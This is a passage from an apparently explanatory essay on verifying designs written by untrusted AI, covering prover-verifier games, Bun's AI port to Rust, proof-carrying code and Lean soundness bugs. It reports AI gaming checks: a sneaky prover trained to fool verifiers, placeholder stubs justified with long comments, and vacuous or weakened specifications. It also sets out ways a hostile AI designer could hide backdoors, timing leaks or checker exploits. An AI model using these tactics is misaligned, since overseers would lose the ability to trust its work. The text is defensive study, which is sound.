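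Other protections do weaken when one supplier writes several parts. A deliberate timing channel needs a hostile sender and a hostile receiver. If two suppliers each have an independent 10% chance of being hostile, both are hostile 1% of the time. If one supplier with the same 10% chance writes both parts, both parts are hostile 10% of the time. Checks between parts also weaken. The helicopter's mission manager had to check the camera's data, but an AI that wrote both could leave a gap in the check that lets through exactly the false data its camera part will send.

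The AI might also design the layout and give some part a permission it doesn't need, with a plausible justification. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. The HACMS tools can prove that their configuration matches the engineers' description of the layout, but they can't check whether that description grants too many permissions.

People, or a system they trust, could therefore handle the layout, the cryptography part and the checks between parts, and let the untrusted AI write the rest. In the camera example, a person would write the few lines that limit turns and the AI would write the image recognition, which is far larger. This works well when a part's output is a number with a safe range, but less well when it is a whole flight plan, because a plan can stay within every numerical limit and still be bad.

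## Answers written so that people can check them

To check a whole plan or argument, somebody has to follow it, which is easier if its author wrote it to be followed. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a language model to write this way. They also trained it to deceive the checker, a step that few tests of readable designs have included.

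Kirchner and colleagues call a model's answers *legible* if people accept the correct ones and can't be fooled by wrong ones that look similar.

### Right answers that people could not follow

The task was to solve grade-school math word problems. In one, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The model has to work out the father's age. Each problem had one known answer, so software could mark the results.

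Kirchner and colleagues first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. As training continued, people with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from a less heavily trained model.

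Nobody had rewarded the model for being obscure. As with Thompson's circuit, the score measured only the result, and an accidental side effect followed.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. The *prover* writes solutions, and the *verifier*, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute in the main experiment, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Depending on its instructions, the prover should get the verifier to accept either correct solutions (the helpful role) or wrong ones (the sneaky role).

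Each round starts with training the verifier to give a correct solution a higher score than an incorrect solution to the same problem. The solutions come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, so they include wrong solutions that earlier verifiers scored highly.

The prover then trains against the new verifier. It writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and any that score below the batch's average get a fixed penalty. For the rest, the reward depends on the prover's role. When a solution scores 0.8 above average, the helpful prover gains 0.8 if the solution is correct and loses 0.8 if it is wrong. The sneaky prover gets the opposite reward.

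In the next round, both models start again from their original state. The only difference is that the verifier's training material now includes the latest sneaky solutions, so the old tricks stop working and the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this game is stable only if the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, the verifier accepts all of them, and it rejects every wrong solution that any prover could write. Real models only approximate this, and nothing guarantees that training will get close.

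The sneaky prover needed more training in each successive round before its wrong solutions scored as well as correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues also trained new attackers, using three different reward schemes. After the first round, none of them could beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three could still beat the smaller standard verifier until a late round.

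With a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the solutions turned into gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the explanation.

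### What the human judges could detect

In the main test, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each solution. Their accuracy and speed on the helpful prover's solutions improved over the rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions as accurately as the original model's, although the trained prover solved many more problems. The training used no human judgements, so writing for a small model had also helped people check the solutions.

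Early sneaky solutions rambled and contradicted themselves, while later ones often contained a single slip. In one example, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet and share the cost equally. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution adds up the rooms correctly, divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and concludes that each flatmate owes $100. The division should give 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75.

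People caught fewer of these wrong solutions as the rounds went on. The evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot in which ten judges had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Still, a decline would not be surprising, because the verifier had trained on earlier sneaky solutions and the judges had not.

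The experiment is therefore better evidence that readable solutions help people judge honest work than that they help people catch deception. It also tested an easy kind of deception, because the only harm a sneaky solution could do was to give a wrong answer, and the researchers already knew the right one. A program with a concealed function can pass every test, and the training method cannot penalize a function that nobody has labelled as wrong.

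### The price of legibility

Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at 20 percentage points. The model reached about 80% accuracy when trained only for correctness and 60% when trained for checkability. According to OpenAI, training for checkability produced half the improvement of training for correctness alone.

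Kirchner and colleagues thought this might overstate the loss of accuracy, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to rewrite the solution for readers.

Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. Their solver reached 57.0% accuracy on grade-school problems, and 56.9% after a separate translator rewrote its solutions. The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, which Kim and Lee note may be partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

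A reader can check a translated maths solution without seeing the original, but a translated program must also be the version that runs. If the tangled original runs instead, the reader has checked only a description of it.

Other recent research looks at the reasoning that models write before they answer, and the cost varies widely:

- *Language.* The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wanted to stop its reasoning from switching between languages. In a test on a smaller model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a reward for keeping to one language left maths performance about the same and made coding slightly worse.
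- *Computing.* In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its reasoning is easier to monitor. The cost is extra computing. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then used for leading models, did not seem to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor.
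- *Capability.* *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how much its reasoning reveals. For one small model the two rose together in maths, and for another they moved in opposite directions.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could use stronger models' reasoning. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and gave two small models progressively longer opening portions of each piece. If a small model can finish the problem from there, the portion contains enough of the steps. More accurate models tended to do slightly worse on this measure, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked eleventh of the 12, though the third most accurate ranked first. The models also differed in many other ways, so the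 correlation doesn't show that accuracy makes reasoning harder to follow.

The 20-point loss therefore seems to result more from one training method than from readability itself. But most of these studies use problems with known answers and short solutions. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), argues that some loss of legibility may be inevitable if AI is to make scientific breakthroughs, because they may require concepts that people don't yet have. Chess players already rely on engines whose best moves they can't fully explain. Carter, too, proposes a "translation layer" between AI research and human readers. Kim and Lee's result is encouraging for that idea, but it comes from grade-school problems, which can be solved without new concepts.

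### Reading half a million lines

Even a clearly written artifact may be too long to read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, had Anthropic's AI model Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, and the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner supervised the work, and the new version was ready to merge after 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

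Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, though dense code would take longer. Reading a program of the original's length once would take about 1,340 hours, or eight months of full-time work. The Rust version has since reached about 780,000 lines, which would take 1,950 hours, roughly a working year. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take the reviewer more than three hours to read.

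Even at 2,000 lines an hour, reading the Rust version would take almost ten weeks, and a second reader who didn't trust the first would have to start again. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, describes the same problem with scientific papers, which AI can now produce with little effort. Every reader has to reconstruct an argument that the author organised once. Ma proposes that authors also publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions, so that readers can check one link at a time. This would make each check easier, but someone would still have to decide whether each link holds.

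### How Sumner checked the port

Sumner did not read the whole port. The checks relied on the old program, an existing set of tests, the Rust compiler and other copies of Claude.

The first safeguard was a constraint on form. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation in which each Rust file matched one of the 1,448 Zig files and behaviour changed as little as possible. A reviewer could then compare a new file with its original instead of working out what the whole program should do. Before the main run, Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to translating common patterns and tried it on three files.

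Two other instances of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, they noticed that new code, which compiled and looked plausible, would release memory while another library was still using it.

When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some functions that failed to compile with empty placeholders, and wrote unusually long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Nobody was trying to hide this habit, though, and a designer who knew the rule could get around it by leaving out the comment.

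Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. Bun's developers have since put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and tested its parsers, which read files and other input, with about 100 billion automatically generated inputs.

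The developers also found 19 faults that the port had introduced and that the reviews and tests had missed. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one, a list was updated as part of a kind of check that Rust removes when it builds a release, so the update ran in test versions of the program but not in the released version. The line was readable, but a reviewer had to know this rule to see the fault.

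By ordinary standards, the port went well. The new version fixed 128 bugs and ran 2 to 5% faster on Sumner's benchmarks. Willison (2026) found it already running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on what he took to be millions of devices.

But these checks were designed to catch mistakes. If Claude had wanted to hide something, the reviewers would have shared its knowledge and probably its blind spots, and might have shared its aim. Kirchner and colleagues tried and failed to make a verifier robust when it was as large as its prover, which is a reason for caution, although nobody trained Bun's writer to fool its reviewers. The tests also could not rule out a secret trigger.

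### What readability buys

A readable answer helps most with errors that a reader would recognise. Someone who can follow the paint problem can redo the division, and someone who sees a placeholder where a function should be knows that work is missing. If the code were tangled, a reader could miss the same faults however many times they read it.

A designer who wants to hide something can put it where readers are likely to overlook it. People have hidden harmful behaviour in short, readable programs, so a short, clearly written design can still conceal something.

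*Odds Law* (2026) offers a way to measure the difference. Suppose a reader accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. When the reader accepts a solution, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of 90/5, or 18. Now suppose a designer searches for wrong solutions that this reader will miss, and the reader accepts 90% of those it submits. The factor falls to 1, so the reader's approval is no longer evidence that a solution is correct. For a check to be useful against a designer who knows how it works, the factor has to stay above 1 even for the wrong solutions that are hardest to detect among those the designer can find. A sound proof checker meets this condition however the designer chose the proof, but no one has shown that human readers do.

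Reading is also more useful when other constraints leave less to read. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors except in blocks that the programmer marks as "unsafe". Bun has about 27,000 lines in such blocks, which a reviewer could read in about 68 hours at the assumed rate. Reading only those lines would not reveal a concealed function that needs no memory error, since it could be anywhere in the other 750,000 lines. The seL4 kernel would take only about 22 hours to read, but its engineers relied on proofs instead.

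## Proofs attached to 123 software libraries

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code*, a way to run a stranger's program without reading it or trusting its author. The author attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program.

The recipient first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only its own memory. The producer then writes a program and a proof that it follows the policy. When both arrive, the recipient's software works out what must be true for the program to comply. For example, if an instruction reads item *i* of a list of *n* items, numbered from 0, the proof must establish that 0 ≤ *i* < *n* every time the instruction runs. A small checker rejects the program if any step in the proof doesn't follow from the ones before it.

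Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so the producer does the hard work. An attacker who alters the program in transit can't get an unsafe version accepted. The recipient's software works out what must be proved from the program that arrived, so either the original proof fails or it shows that the altered program is also safe. Native Client had to reject any program that its checker couldn't analyse unaided, whereas a producer of proof-carrying code can use an unusual layout and supply the argument that it is safe.

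The same reasoning applies when the producer is an AI. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

For most software, though, the proofs took too much work to be practical. seL4's proofs took about 20 person-years, and language models were of little help at first. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a test in which the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks but a successful proof for only 3.6%, with one attempt at each.

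### Turning tests into theorems

By October 2026 this had changed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification (proving mathematically that software has stated properties).

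The project used existing tests to decide what to prove about each library. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, or running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to some part of the library.

A fuzz test can show that the program finishes normally on one input. Anthropic and Theorem proved that it does so on every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, whereas Bun's developers tried 100 billion inputs, a 12-digit number.

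EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of 239 entry points, the compiled program has been proved to exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a line that stops a program if some condition is false. Without assertions, the theorem covers only crashes and memory errors, but adding them can make it much stronger. For example, if a test compresses a file, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, the theorem guarantees a match for every file under the limit.

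Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, the language formerly called Coq that RockSalt's developers used, and Rocq's small core program checked them. The work took a few weeks. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. At the reading speed assumed for Bun, one person would need about 230 years to read all 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them because Rocq's core program checks them.

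### The bugs that the proofs exposed

A failed attempt to prove that code is correct can reveal a bug, because a false theorem can't be proved. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for data, and an attacker who controls the input can sometimes use this to take over the program.

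The proofs rule out overflows that a hostile contributor planted as well as accidental ones, because the theorem is false if any input within the limits can cause an overflow.

Where Claude changed the code first, the theorem covers the repaired version, and someone still has to review the repair. A library that rejects every input never crashes, so an AI could make a difficult theorem true by quietly disabling the feature that caused the trouble. It could also use the repair to insert something else. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for entry points that needed no changes and the specifications for those Claude could not prove.

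### Limits of the no-crash proofs

The theorems apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux. They cover only the chosen entry points, so parts of the library that no fuzz test reaches may contain any kind of bug.

Most PCs and servers use x86 processors instead, and phones use Arm. Source code can contain passages that a compiler includes only for one type of processor, so a designer could hide an overflow in an x86-only passage. The RISC-V program would not contain the overflow, so the proof would be valid but would not cover the flaw in the PC version.

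Other teams have begun to prove theorems about code for the more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program from start to finish. Working with 64-bit Arm code, Chaudhuri and colleagues proved theorems about the unmodified implementation of the Signal protocol.

When proofs are about compiled code, the compiler doesn't have to be trusted and each programming language doesn't need its own model. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes this but warns that much must still be trusted, including the models of the processor and of Linux. Proof checkers can also have flaws.

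*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes a tester using Claude to attack a program that had proofs in Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. Over 105 million runs, the application's own code produced no memory errors. The tester still found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

### A login program with a master password

Suppose an AI writes a login program that looks up an account, compares the submitted password with the stored one, and accepts or rejects the login. The AI also adds a line that makes the program accept a master password for any account.

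This program could meet a requirement for a no-crash proof, just as it could meet Native Client's rules. It finishes normally on every input, so Rocq would correctly accept a proof that it never crashes. The master password is what Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls a logic bug, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

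To exclude the master password, someone has to write the implicit rule down:

*For every list of accounts, every name and every password, the program answers yes if and only if the list contains an account with that name and that password.*

If Alice's password in the list is "tulip" and someone submits her name with the master password, the program returns yes although the specification requires no. This case makes the theorem false, so no valid proof of it exists. Even an AI that knows the specification and the checker in complete detail has to remove the master password or deliver a program without a proof.

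The words "and only if" are essential. Without them, the specification requires only that people with the right password get in, and the program meets that requirement. A reader could easily accept the weaker version because it describes what most people expect of a login page and is consistent with every ordinary test.

Even the full version of the specification covers only the program's answer, so the program could still write each password to a file that the AI's accomplice can read. The specification can prevent this by also requiring that the program produce no output except yes or no.

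The program may then leak the password through timing. If it compares passwords letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch, it takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right. An eight-letter lowercase password has about 209 billion possibilities, but an attacker who can measure the delay precisely can find it one letter at a time, with at most 26 guesses per letter and 208 in total. Many programmers have written comparisons like this by accident, so an AI that did it on purpose could plausibly call it a mistake. To rule out the leak, the specification has to require that the running time not depend on the stored password, and the model of the processor has to include time.

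Suppose the program gives each person who logs in a long number that identifies their session, and the specification requires all these numbers to be different. Because the designer makes any choice the specification leaves open, the AI can generate the numbers with a formula that only it knows. They will all be different and look random, but the AI can predict them and take over anyone's session.

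People can specify properties far more demanding than the absence of crashes. For example, the theorems of Chaudhuri and colleagues include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. But somebody had to think of each property and know how to define it.

### Programs that passed with almost nothing to prove

The login specification fell short because its author overlooked something. AI systems can also produce "verified" programs whose specifications barely constrain the answer. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found this with Claude Opus 4.7 in *Verified but Vacuous*.

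They first reproduced an existing method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and software then translates them into Python. A Dafny programmer can use an "ensures" clause to state what must be true of a result, and the verifier tries to prove it. Without such a clause, the verifier still checks other properties, such as whether the program eventually stops, but not whether its answer is right.

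HumanEval, one of the benchmarks, has 164 short programming problems. The model made ten attempts at each, and the verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no ensures clause, and 3.4% had one that referred to nothing in the specification. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a function or predicate (a named condition, such as "this list is sorted") defined in the specification. That share was almost as low on two other benchmarks, at 2.7% and 2.3%.

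Vempaty and colleagues caution that a specification can be meaningful without mentioning a predicate defined elsewhere. For example, a clause can require the result to equal twice the input. A clause that does mention such a predicate can still be empty if the predicate is always true. They also don't blame the model, because its programs had the same form as the example in the method's prompt, which had no ensures clause and relied on test cases that Dafny assumes to succeed.

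Their own, stricter system accepts a component only if it is tied to the specification. This doesn't guarantee a good specification either. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any number that is at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes.

On one set of Rust problems, 124 of the 1,080 programs that the strict system had fully verified (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a harder set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications are the most obvious explanation, though Vempaty and colleagues note that faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures.

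They then took the 1,316 programs on the harder set that had a proof and a clean test result, and checked their specifications directly. One check turns a specification into a small program and tests whether it rejects answers known to be wrong. Only 535, or 41%, passed all the checks. So even when the code was apparently right, the specification often didn't match the problem.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that an AI rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove. In their example, researchers asked a model, with no instruction to deceive, to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. An if-then statement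 with an impossible condition is true whatever follows, so the false claim became provable.

Someone comparing the two versions would see the same equation in both, and might take the difference in how Lean's version declares *x* for a formality. Having another AI check them helps only partly. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications for Rust programs.

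A proof can also be about the wrong program. When another group asked for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, Claude returned what was essentially a published model of the algorithm that Etcd is based on. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Theorems about compiled code avoid this problem because they are about the same bytes that the processor runs.

### What it costs to require a proof

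Writing proofs used to be the main work in verifying software. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a compiler that people verified by hand, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. The 2026 project needed far more proof relative to its code, but little human labour to write it. Its few weeks are not comparable to the time it took to verify the seL4 kernel, because seL4's proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, and most of the new theorems show much less. However, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. That theorem is closer to seL4's, and it was possible because people had already written the standard.

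A rule that rejects unproved programs will reject many that work. Vempaty and colleagues' strict system produced a fully verified program in 1,080 of 2,080 attempts on the easier Rust set, and in 1,545 of 6,870 on the harder one. More attempts can make up for some of these failures, but they require more computing.

Proofs need not make programs slower. Where Claude proved a theorem about a library without changing it, the library runs exactly as fast as before. Leip notes that working with machine code makes it possible to verify even hand-optimised instructions. The pressure towards simpler designs is harder to avoid. The October theorems don't cover libraries that depend on several threads, and seL4's engineers had to give up ordinary device interrupts to prove their theorem about information flow. An AI that must deliver a proof with each program will probably choose designs that are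 easy to prove things about and give up some efficient ones.

The largest drawback may be that nobody can write a specification for some designs. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, with a simple job that mathematics can describe. A user interface is like the car's seat, which has guidelines and matters of taste but no formula for a correct one. A proof can show that a button never crashes the program, but not that the screen is clear.

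In other cases a precise specification could exist, but no one has written it. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, explain that Python has a manual but no exact definition, and that in practice its main implementation, CPython, defines how it behaves. They had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test the copies against the real program, and prove theorems about them. By November 2026, the agents had covered about 16% of CPython, and the work had produced 418 bug reports.

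Deriving a specification from existing code works only if people trust that code. If CPython contained a concealed function, a faithful specification would include it, and a proof that a new version of Python matches the specification would show that the new version contains it too.

### Proofs for tax bills and driving

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends Necula's idea from programs to AI answers and decisions, and calls this *proof-carrying output*. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate for any input *x* and output *y*. The output complies if φ(*x*, *y*) = 1, and the AI must supply a proof of this with the output.

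Suppose a tax rule requires a person to pay 20% of any income above $10,000. The AI receives a signed statement showing $40,000 of income and answers that the tax is $6,000. It can prove that this answer complies with the rule, and no such proof exists for an answer of $5,000.

Before acting on the answer, the recipient records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer and the proof in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The entry also includes the time and the version of the checker. The recipient reveals the proof only if an auditor asks for it. Anyone who later disputes the decision can't deny what the AI answered or which rule applied. Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax calculations, rules for self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations.

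The method covers only rules written in a form of logic that a computer can always decide, or rules that describe signals, such as a vehicle's speed, over a limited period. It does not cover free-form prose, and it does not check whether the specification is correct or the inputs are authentic. A proof that $6,000 is the right tax on $40,000 is still valid if the person really earned $60,000.

These exclusions cover much of what people would want from a very capable AI. A research plan or advice is mostly prose, and its quality depends on facts that no signed document contains. Even within the permitted scope, many outputs may comply with a rule, and the AI chooses among them. A self-driving taxi could prove that it obeys every traffic law while choosing routes that pass the shops of a company it secretly favours.

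### Who writes the specification

If the designer is untrusted, someone else has to decide what the specification requires. An AI that writes both the program and the specification can weaken "if and only if" to "if", and every later step will work as intended without catching the omission. The AI may still write the proof, because an invalid proof will fail the check.

The work on the 123 libraries came close to this division of labour. The libraries already had fuzz tests, and an automatic conversion turned these into theorems before Claude started on the proofs. Claude therefore had little room to choose an easier goal, though the goals were modest because fuzz tests mostly detect crashes.

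Software can derive a stronger specification when there is a trusted original to compare with. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating from Rocq to Lean. The tool reads the Rocq source and generates a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy, so the AI doing the translation cannot influence the theorem. This approach would suit tasks like Bun's port from Zig to Rust, if someone built such a tool for those languages. A theorem that the old and new programs behave alike would have been false for the release build that skipped a list update.

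A new program has no original, so people have to write its specification or at least approve it. Chaudhuri and colleagues used an AI agent to write their specifications under human guidance. Their provers' proofs then counted only if Lean accepted them against the approved version. The trusted specifications and the model of the processor together had about 26,000 lines, which a reviewer could read in 65 hours at 400 lines an hour. Reading the 6.5 million lines of proof would take more than 16,000 hours. The company Axiom also has people review the specification and uses software to check that its AI has proved the theorem it was given and not an altered one.

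When an untrusted AI drafts the specification, the reviewer again has to find flaws by reading. There is much less to read, but the reviewer has to notice what is missing. As a precaution, the reviewer can test the draft on known bad programs, much as Vempaty and colleagues tested specifications on wrong answers. For the login specification, the reviewer could write a program with a master password and check whether it satisfies the draft. If it does, the draft is too weak. The reviewer should choose the bad programs without the AI's help, since the AI could pick ones that its draft rejects.

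## The false Collatz proof that two checkers accepted

A proof requirement keeps the master password out of the login program only if the proof checker rejects every invalid proof. In July 2026, Lean's checker and an independent checker both accepted an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar had used AI to help produce it.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, so a disproof has to show that some number never does. Kumar's proof passed only because of bugs in the checkers, so it is no evidence against the conjecture.

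### What follows from one false theorem

A proof assistant such as Lean is a large program, with an editor, automated tools that search for proof steps, and ways for users to extend the language. Most of it doesn't have to be correct. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that a small, carefully written part called the *kernel* checks every step of the finished proof against the rules of the logic. If a faulty tool produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it.

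According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, Lean's kernel works out the type of each expression, determines whether two expressions are equal, and checks definitions of new kinds of data, such as lists and trees.

One mistake in the kernel can make every statement provable. Suppose the kernel has accepted proofs of both a statement *P* and its negation. From the proof of *P*, "*P* or *Q*" follows for any statement *Q*. Since *P* has also been proved false, *Q* follows. *Q* could be the claim that some number never reaches 1, or that a login program has no master password when it does have one.

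Any theorem follows from False, Lean's standard false statement. A bug that lets someone prove False is called a *soundness bug*. A designer who has one can use it to produce a proof that a design meets any specification, however strict, even if it doesn't.

### From publication to fix

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, wrote a postmortem of the episode, and skybrian quotes it at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kumar published the proof on 25 July. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

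The independent checker was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof because it left out a check on certain data definitions. nanoda made that check, but a week-old version accepted the proof because an unrelated bug made it leave out a different one. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the fix was available about a week before Gopinathan's report. The latest version of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

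Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, only the bug in Lean's kernel was a new discovery. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that the two bugs were found around the same time because models had recently become strong enough to find them. Consistent with this, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describes a different soundness bug in the kernel that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

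Max von Hippel, who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, explains that Kumar used the proof to publicise his company, which uses a verified proof checker he had helped to write. Kumar was not trying to pass off the result as real. According to von Hippel, everyone who reviewed the proof could tell that it cheated, and so could Claude. The episode therefore shows what a person with AI help can get past two checkers, and is not a case of an AI deceiving its user.

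### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof is a sincere attempt at a valid proof, but may contain mistakes. Malicious code is designed to mislead people, exploit bugs or take over the computer. Lean's developers count all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

They recommend different checks for different levels of risk. Some of these checks cover *axioms*, statements that a proof assumes without proving. Lean has three standard axioms, and users can add others. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean treats the "sorry" as another axiom.

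| Check | What it catches | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor, which show that the kernel accepted this theorem | Gaps in this theorem's proof, and honest bugs in the tools that found it | The authors of all imported libraries, including that they left no gaps and added no false axioms |
| A list of every axiom the theorem depends on | Gaps and extra axioms anywhere in the chain of theorems | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
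| lean4checker, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that code has added to Lean's records without the kernel's approval | That no author is skilled and hostile enough to corrupt the stored files or the computer |
| comparator with several kernels | Deliberately hostile proofs, and bugs that only some of the kernels have | Lean's logic, comparator, its sandbox, the statement of the theorem, and that no bug affects every kernel at once |

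To use comparator, someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem without a proof. The untrusted party then submits a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. Even processing the solution is dangerous, because Lean files can run arbitrary programs as Lean reads them. Such a program could tamper with the computer or change what the theorem's symbols mean. Comparator therefore processes the solution in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.

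Outside the sandbox, comparator makes three checks on this data. The theorem and every definition it uses must match the challenge exactly, the proof may use only the permitted axioms, and every kernel the user has selected must accept the proof. For possibly malicious proofs, the developers recommend always choosing the "paranoid" option, which adds several independently written kernels to Lean's own.

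The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* confirms that the July bug could get past comparator. The sandbox and the comparison of theorems didn't protect against it because the bug was in the kernel. Only another kernel could have caught the false proof, and the out-of-date nanoda did not.

### What a second kernel adds

Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 10,000, and their errors are independent. A proof with an accidental fault would then get past both about once in 100 million times. But if a designer knows a bug in each kernel and can write a proof that exploits both, that proof will pass every time. The July bug was particularly suitable for this because, as the release notes warn, its nature meant that someone could combine it with unrelated bugs in other checkers.

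Such a designer needs a working bug in every kernel at the same time. If the chance of having one is 10% for each kernel, and the kernels are independent, the chance of having one in every kernel is 1% for two kernels and 1 in 100,000 for five. If better AI raises the chance to 50% per kernel, extra kernels still help, but much less, because the designer can defeat all five about 3% of the time.

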